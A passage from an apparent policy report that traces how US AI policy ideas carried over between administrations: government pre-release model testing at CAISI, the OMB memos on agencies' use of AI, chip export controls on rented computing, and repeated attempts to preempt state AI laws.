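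OpenAI objected, and in a policy blueprint that June it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's testing and relationships with companies. Companies lobbying for a stronger inspector is a little unusual, but OpenAI had worked with CAISI since 2024, and the alternative was a classified process under an intelligence agency. A company in that position could want a capable civilian tester for both safety and commercial reasons.

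Some members of Congress wanted to protect CAISI by statute, and on 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would address a weakness exposed in 2026. CAISI had survived a change of president, but White House officials could still remove its director and stop its publications without asking Congress.

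In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found the unit in worse shape. Fall had resigned after a few months, leaving NIST's head as acting director. Former officials said that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. The unit also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's order of 29 September that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that order. The unit's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

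Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would tone down its findings to suit the industry. CAISI no longer published assessments, so outsiders would have struggled to tell whether they had.

Federal attention had meanwhile moved to September's voluntary accord and its private auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December officials and the signatories set dates for the companies' auditors and internal controls. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing would still have if companies also hired their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it has hired or limit what that evaluator sees, although under the voluntary agreements it can also limit CAISSI's access.

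New York started its own programme in November. Researchers at a state centre at Binghamton University will test advanced models, using computers that the state and private partners paid for. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the researchers can study only what companies make public. The programme therefore repeats the idea of government testing but without early access, which would let officials find a danger before attackers could use it.

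### Inherited idea or response to a shock?

Trump's June order has two plausible explanations. The first is that his officials inherited both the idea of testing models before release and an office that could do it. When Mythos appeared, the government already had testing agreements, experienced staff and a taskforce of experts from other agencies, so early access was the obvious request. The second is that Mythos would have led any administration to ask for early access, whatever Biden had done. Officials had just learned that a company could build a tool for breaking into their networks, and they wanted to see the next one before hackers did.

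The order's contents fit the second account better. It covers only cyber capabilities, which Mythos was known for, while the institute had always tested for biological and chemical risks too. It puts the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge. The May draft didn't include the Commerce Department among the officials to consult, though someone copying the Biden-era arrangement would have started with that department. The timing also fits that account, since Trump signed the order more than a year after the revocation but within two months of the Mythos preview.

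However, the drafters may have known the existing programme well and left Commerce out on purpose. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials were upset because they thought the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. They also thought that Cairncross wanted more control over testing. If they were right, the order may be based on the existing programme and also be an attempt to take it over.

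The shock of Mythos also can't explain the testing that came before it. The Action Plan gave CAISI its national-security role nine months before Mythos, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been under testing agreements since 2024. The most likely explanation is that CAISI's programme was inherited from earlier policy, while Mythos prompted the White House's sudden interest in having a programme of its own. It is harder to tell whether the older programme made the new framework quicker to write.

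A few kinds of evidence would help to separate the two accounts:

- The framework's text could be compared with the agreements of 2024. Matching clauses on confidentiality or on reduced safeguards would suggest copying, particularly if they were oddly worded.
- Drafting records would show whether Cairncross's office asked CAISI for its agreements, and whether anyone from the old institute worked on the text.
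- A White House draft from before April 2026 that proposed early access would count strongly against the idea that Mythos was the sole cause.
- Governments that had no testing institute when Mythos appeared offer a comparison. If several of them came up with a similar period of early access, the American order probably didn't need a Biden-era model either.

Only the last of these is open to outsiders while the White House keeps the framework and its drafts to itself.

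## Federal rules rescinded and rewritten: agency use of AI and chip exports

The government published both the old and new texts of two other Biden-era policies, so outsiders can compare them. In April 2025, OMB rewrote its rules for federal agencies' use of AI, ten weeks after Trump told it to. A month later, the Commerce Department dropped a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in November 2026 it issued narrower controls.

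### The two OMB memoranda

Executive Order 14110 told OMB to write the first rules on agency use of AI. OMB's director issued them as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), replaced it. Agencies use AI to help decide who gets a benefit, whom to investigate and how to treat a patient, and both memos try to limit the harm from mistakes.

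ARI had expected trouble for M-24-10 because the new administration disliked its language about "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. When M-25-21 came out, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI, according to the White House (2025). OMB dropped the two labels but kept most of the procedures attached to them.

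| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Older source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Designate within 60 days | "Retain or designate" within 60 days | Biden's order; some duties from Executive Order 13960 |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly | Yearly | Executive Order 13960 and a 2022 statute |
| Compliance plan | Every two years until 2036 | Every two years until 2036 | A 2020 statute |
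| Label for risky uses | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" | None known |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both labels, six more for rights | Seven | General principles in Executive Order 13960 |
| Waivers | From the chief AI officer, with written reasons | The same | None known |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 | None known |

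Under both memos, the strict rules apply when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The agency must test the system and write an impact assessment before using it. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and make sure people can step in. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system.

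The waiver clause shows how closely OMB worked from the old text. In both versions a chief AI officer may excuse a system from a practice that "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or would increase risks overall. The officer can't delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

OMB also seems to have left an old cross-reference from M-24-10 in M-25-21, which explicitly replaces it. M-25-21 refers readers to "the definition provided in Section 6" to decide whether a use is high-impact, but the definitions, which were in section 6 of M-24-10, are now in section 5.

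### What OMB removed

The provisions on equity and discrimination lost the most. Under M-24-10, an agency using rights-impacting AI had to:

- check whether the system worked significantly worse for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or decreased equity;
- stop using it for decisions if the agency couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination;
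- consult the communities it affected;
- tell people when AI had led to a decision against them;
- let people opt for a human instead, where practicable.

M-25-21 has none of these duties in that form. It requires agencies to offer the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate, and says participants in pilot projects should be able to opt out when possible. People can still appeal a decision. But agencies no longer have the duty to notify them, so many won't know AI was involved, and the right to appeal is probably less useful than it was.

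Some protection against discrimination remains. An impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination, and agencies must watch for violations of civil rights law. OMB ties these requirements to the AI in Government Act of 2020. M-24-10 took its definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" from Executive Order 14091, a Biden order on racial equity that Trump revoked on the same day he revoked Biden's AI order. The requirements with a basis in statute survived better than the definitions that relied on Biden's order.

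OMB later issued a memo requiring the language models that agencies buy to follow "unbiased AI" principles, according to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026). Those principles concern political slant in a model's answers, so they don't restore the equity provision in M-24-10, which concerned whether a system treated some groups of people worse than others.

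A less conspicuous change, to how agencies identify risky uses of AI, may matter as much. Both memos list uses that agencies must presume to be risky. OMB cut the list from 28 entries to 15, partly by merging entries, and dropped voting systems, the monitoring of students and emotion detection. It also made the presumption easier to overturn. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use wasn't risky, and only after a documented risk assessment. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can decide and need only notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB gets the details if it asks for them.

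### What agencies did with the rules

Agencies have used this discretion very differently. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that the Department of Health and Human Services had labelled two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Veterans Affairs had labelled 59% and the Justice Department 36%. A year earlier, the health department had planned extra risk management for a few uses, but those uses were no longer in the stricter category. One was a project to process data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families.

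For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the April 2026 deadline. Some had complied, some had reclassified their uses, and a few seemed to have missed it. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 deployed systems, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Later that year, the Treasury's tax inspector general reviewed five high-impact systems at the Internal Revenue Service. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment, and the agency had assessed the other three under guidance that predated the M-25-21 rewrite.

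The rules can also come to cover less without any change to their text. M-25-21 still lists "pre-employment screening" for federal jobs among the uses presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If agencies follow that advice, the clause will cover much less.

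The inventories have fared better. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the rise is due to fuller reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, but said its actual use hadn't changed much.

### How much of this was Biden's to begin with

The inventories are a poor test of whether Biden's ideas survived, because Trump had ordered them first. His *Executive Order 13960* (2020), issued a few weeks before the end of his first term, set principles for agencies' use of AI. It also required agencies to list their uses and share the lists with the public where practicable, as GovCDOIQ's *Federal AI Use Case Repository* explains. Congress then required inventories in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The act also requires OMB to consider the order's principles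 when it writes its guidance, as the statutory text in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* shows. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the 2025 memos to the first Trump administration.

The compliance plans are an even weaker test. Both memos require them until 2036, but that schedule comes from the AI in Government Act.

Biden's order created the post of chief AI officer, although Trump's 2020 order had already made agencies name officials responsible for AI. M-25-21 cites the 2020 order and Trump's Executive Order 14179 as the basis for the post and leaves out Biden's. OMB under Trump could keep the post more easily by presenting it as Trump's own idea.

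The remaining provisions are the label for risky uses, the duty to stop using systems that fall short, and the waiver clause. These seem to have come from M-24-10, and they are the best evidence that Biden's policy outlasted his presidency. Officials who had been told to remove barriers to AI kept them, but moved the deadline for agencies to comply from December 2024 to April 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

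The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exceptions and policies that in effect sorted countries into three tiers:

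- Buyers in 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could get chips without applying for a licence.
- Buyers in most other countries could expect approval until their country reached a cap.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, could expect refusal.

BIS measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. The rule let a single buyer outside the embargoed countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without any of this counting towards its country's cap. Trusted companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but US and allied operators that did so had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and certain allied and partner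 countries.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, which the US had not done before. Limiting chip exports is of little use if a foreign company can get a copy of the finished model. The restriction applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's AI order, but BIS exempted weights that anyone could download.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Many accounts date the rescission to that day, but the rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months. BIS withdrew it in November 2026, noting that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

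### Renting what you can't buy

Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

BIS released an interim rule on this practice on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to a company based in China or another embargoed country.

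Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. Those chips total 8 million TPP, below the threshold. If the operator then adds 300 more at a second site and links the two, the total becomes 12.8 million and the operator needs a licence, even if the chips arrived years earlier. Operators who were already over the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence.

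The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that American companies operating there are exempt but must report monthly.

### Whether the new rule descends from the old one

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) makes the connection in its title, and the connection has some basis. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted rentals too, because a Chinese company that trained a large enough model on rented chips would have needed a licence to transfer the model's weights to China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis named Malaysia and Brazil, both of which are on the list of five, among the places where Chinese companies were getting access to chips.

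The new rule's drafting suggests a different origin, though. It has no worldwide licence, national caps or tiers. It measures chips in TPP and applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, but BIS was already using both criteria in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the October 2023 rule extended chip licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips around the controls. The five new countries join that list.

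BIS traces the new rule to October 2023, when it banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. It now says the ban always covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company rented. BIS has reasons to prefer this account, which makes past rentals illegal and spares the Trump administration from crediting a Biden rule it had scrapped.

It is also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier statements. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its earlier advice that providing computing power as a service wasn't subject to export controls. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The House first passed a version in September 2024, four months before the Diffusion Rule. In April 2024, Akin's *Commerce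 Issues Corrections Rule* already treated controls on rented computing as an open question.

The rental rule most likely grew out of the 2023 controls and the debate over the bill. The Diffusion Rule was an earlier and fairly different attempt at the same problem.

Another part of the November rule builds more clearly on a Biden-era rule. It tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. Biden's officials had set out such checks in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published three days after they announced the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration kept the factory rule.

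### Location checks and the defence bill

The Diffusion Rule relied on caps and on vetting the companies that ran data centres, and did not require chips to report their location. Senators took up that idea in the Chip Security Act, which they introduced in May 2025, a few days before BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The bill would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a means of checking their location, so that officials could find out if a chip sold to Singapore was now in Shenzhen.

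In November 2026 members of both parties tried to add text from this and other chip bills to the 2027 defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it often carries unrelated measures. One candidate was the AI OVERWATCH Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version that would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported including chip restrictions. As of 1 December lawmakers were still circulating possible wording, and none of it was law. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

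| Idea | In the Diffusion Rule? | Likeliest origin | State at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on chips for most countries | Yes | The Diffusion Rule | Rescinded |
| Control on model weights | Yes | The Diffusion Rule | Rescinded |
| Licences for chips rented to Chinese companies | Indirectly | October 2023 rule and the Remote Access Security Act | In the interim rule |
| Licences for five more countries | As part of the worldwide system | October 2023 list of countries | In the interim rule |
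| Location checks | Not on the chips themselves | Chip Security Act | Proposed; Nvidia requires some |
| Permanent ban on selling the best chips to China | No, but BIS already restricted such sales | Controls from October 2022 | Proposed |

Only the Diffusion Rule's two most distinctive ideas, national caps and the control on weights, haven't come back.

### A rewrite and a return

Both agencies had their old text to work from, so that does not explain the difference between the two cases. OMB revised its own memo in ten weeks and kept whole clauses. BIS officials could have cut down the Diffusion Rule, which was still formally part of the agency's regulations, but they chose not to.

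Legal requirements explain more of the difference between the two outcomes. Congress requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so Trump's officials had to replace M-24-10, not just rescind it. They needed to do so quickly, and editing the old memo was the easiest way. No statute required Commerce to ration chips worldwide, so it could drop the Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

The chip controls also had to wait for political support. In December 2025 the administration had instead agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had close ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials believed to be a Chinese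 intelligence asset. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. BIS released its rule eighteen days after that report.

The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents. The rule is 132 pages long, and officials could hardly have written it in eighteen days. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. Most of the text was presumably ready before the news broke. If so, having a finished draft sped up the response, but Trump's own officials had written that draft.

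## The moratorium on state AI laws: a deregulatory idea that kept returning

Most of the templates so far put duties on AI companies or on agencies that use AI. Supporters of lighter regulation have their own template, a federal rule that stops states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025, but its supporters brought it back six times in different forms over the following year.

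### Ten years, then five, then none

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The main exception was for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state laws.

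Senators can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore made the moratorium a condition of new broadband funding, so states that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the term to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition.

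House Republican leaders next considered adding the moratorium to the annual defence bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper for a think tank that opposes preemption, dates the first reports of this to 17 November 2025 and Trump's endorsement to the next day. That attempt also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes.

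### What a president can do without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order works indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's money not needed for building networks. Cruz had also used broadband funding as leverage six months earlier, which is the best evidence that the order reused parts of the failed moratorium.

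Two of the later attempts came out of this order, so they are weaker evidence of persistence than they look. Trump told White House advisers to write a recommendation for Congress, and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement. He also told the advisers not to propose displacing state laws on child safety or on states' own purchases of AI.

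The White House released its recommendation, a legislative framework, on 20 March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It also argued that states should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalise developers when other people break the law with their models. States could still enforce general child-protection laws. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

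On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed statement. Under the statement's theory, federal regulation displaces state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if Congress never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement describes how an agency interprets the law, and judges are free to disagree. At the end of November the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

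EPIC's director, Alan Butler, made a similar objection to the executive order. He is probably right about the law, but states can give way before a court decides anything. Colorado rewrote its AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. In Utah, the White House got its way without a lawsuit. In February, it wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's bill on safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

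### Preemption with something in return

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium, but he now accepted a ban that was seven years shorter, did not cover laws on use, and came with federal rules to replace the state ones.

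Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would displace. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other partly concerns watermarks on AI-generated content. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The worry is reasonable because development and use are hard to separate. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, looks like a rule about use, but a developer might have to train its model differently to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

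Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER bill in July. The full text is in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk:

- disclosing how they manage and test for it;
- having outsiders audit or verify their work;
- reporting incidents to governments.

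States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over state agencies' own AI. Trump had told his advisers to leave the last two subjects alone. The two California laws would apparently survive, since neither is about catastrophic risk.

These changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI, which had run advertisements in Massachusetts against the preemption clause, was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

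But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so Section 9 would last until Congress changed it. That made the July bill a bigger threat to the three state frontier laws than the June draft. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover laws already on the books, because it stops states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists all three laws as targets.

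The July bill could also leave a year in which neither state nor federal framework duties apply. Large developers would not owe a federal safety framework until a year after enactment, but section 9 has no matching delay. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California and New York would apparently have to stop enforcing their framework duties that day, and nothing would replace them until March 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws alone until the federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

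| Attempt | Duration | State laws affected | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Ten years, cut to five in a failed compromise | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | None, since the Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | No agreed text | No agreed text | None, since Congress left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Until a president revokes it | Those that officials consider "onerous" | Binds federal agencies only |
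| White House framework, March 2026 | Left to Congress | Laws on AI development and some on its use | Advice |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three years | Laws on AI development | Discussion draft |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | Until the FTC withdraws it | Laws that conflict with federal regulation | Proposal that would not bind courts |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | No limit | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Bill in Congress |

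### The case for one standard, and the case against

Obernolte says his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The industry mostly argues that obeying many different laws is costly. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made this case at a panel on 1 December 2026. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports Schruers's example of online services that must verify users' ages but may not collect or keep the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers thinks these costs fall hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from the strictest states.

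CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own guess that companies would adopt AI faster. Its count of state activity is easier to accept: legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

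Opponents think states are the only legislatures likely to act. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. He thinks state lawmakers have been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. Fiefia, a Republican, told the December panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER bill supports his point, since its drafters took much of it from state laws. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve real conflicts between state and federal law.

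"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia also said. Keith links the remark to the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year clause was in the June draft. If three years is too long, the July bill's clause, which has no time limit, is presumably worse.

The argument for uniformity seems fairly strong for the scores of state laws on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes. It is much weaker for the three frontier laws, the ones section 9(b) would displace. Those laws are nearly identical, and their heavier duties fall only on large developers, which can comply with all three by following the strictest deadline and audit rule. There is no obvious conflict among them like Schruers's example of two laws that a company can't obey at once.

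Fiefia, one of the opponents, wants states to handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud, and Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But that is close to how the July bill divides the work, and it would leave little of his own Utah proposal except the child-protection plan. He and Obernolte may disagree mainly about whether Congress can be trusted to pass strong enough rules and keep them up to date.

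### From ceiling to floor

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER bill in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In the midterm elections that followed, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate 56–44, Lau and colleagues report.

Trahan, a Democrat, released a new summary of the bill on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes its aim as "to create a federal floor", so stricter state laws would stand. She had not released the bill's text by 29 November. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Politico also reported that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI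 systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

The election is the most likely reason for the reversal. Critics had objected to a federal ceiling since June, and in July the sponsors narrowed theirs but kept it. In a Republican House, Trahan needed a Republican partner to have much chance of passing anything, but she won't need one from January 2027. House Democrats elected Ted Lieu as their caucus chair the day before Trahan released the summary. He has said he would reject a ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will also join the House in January.

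Democrats can't enact a floor just by winning both chambers. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators. Bills that haven't passed also expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER bill's sponsors will probably have to choose a version to reintroduce. At the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

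A floor would also be harder to apply than it sounds. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The June draft generally allowed 15 days, and if Trahan's new bill did the same, New York's deadline would be stricter. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in total, compared with $1 million a day in the July bill. A court comparing the laws clause by clause would probably keep New York's deadline. If it compared them as a whole, it could find either one stricter. A floor would also leave in place much of the variation between states that companies wanted Congress to remove.

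### Drafts on both sides

The people who wanted to limit state regulation improved their template much as safety advocates improved theirs. They began with a ban on enforcing almost any state AI law. A year later they had a clause with defined subjects and a list of exceptions, attached to federal duties that could attract Democratic votes. Only the function of limiting state regulation persisted in every version, but drafters also reused particular parts, such as the broadband condition and the exceptions for children and state purchasing.

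The idea may not have depended on old drafts to keep going. Technology companies had been asking Congress to preempt state privacy laws for years before the AI moratorium, and they would probably have asked for something similar on AI even if nobody had saved the 2025 text. The same doubt applies to safety rules. A template may return because its supporters still have money and allies, in which case the draft saves them some work but doesn't explain why they persist.

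If drafts do help, they help whichever side has the votes. By mid-2026 congressional staff had well-tested language for safety frameworks and for stopping states from requiring them, and Obernolte and Trahan put both in one bill. The safety language may have made it easier to win support for preemption, because the sponsors could offer Democrats federal rules that states had already tried. Policy knowledge may well accumulate, but that is no reason to expect policy to become stricter over time.

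The July bill also shows a problem with judging a text's success by how often later drafters copy it. The bill repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word, but it would make SB 53's framework duty unenforceable, along with those of New York and Illinois. Anyone who wants to abolish that duty now has to do so in three states. Under the bill, they would only have to do so at the federal level, or persuade the new Under Secretary to set weak minimum requirements. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules, but their states couldn't pass stricter ones.

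## Ideas that shrank or did not return

Following every clause of an old text forwards is a fairer test of which ideas last than tracing the clauses of current laws backwards, which finds only ideas that survived. By the trade group CCIA's count, about eight in nine of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 did not become law that year. Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 1047 suit this test well because legislators passed both in 2024 and neither ever bound a company.

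### Colorado's duty of care

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers of these systems and the businesses using them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", according to the legislature's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The bill's text, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, race, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition includes impact, a company could have breached the duty without meaning to treat anyone worse.

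Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the act told companies how to meet it. A court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise, if the deployer did the following:

- ran a risk-management programme, for which the act pointed to existing standards such as NIST's;
- completed an impact assessment of the system, and reviewed the system every year for discrimination;
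- told people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them, and let them correct their data and appeal to a human;
- published a summary of the high-risk systems it used;
- reported any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

### Delays, lawsuits and a rewrite

Polis signed the act but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation. Five other leading Colorado Democrats, including the attorney general who would have enforced it, later pressed for a delay, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A working group that Polis had convened proposed a narrower law on 17 March 2026.

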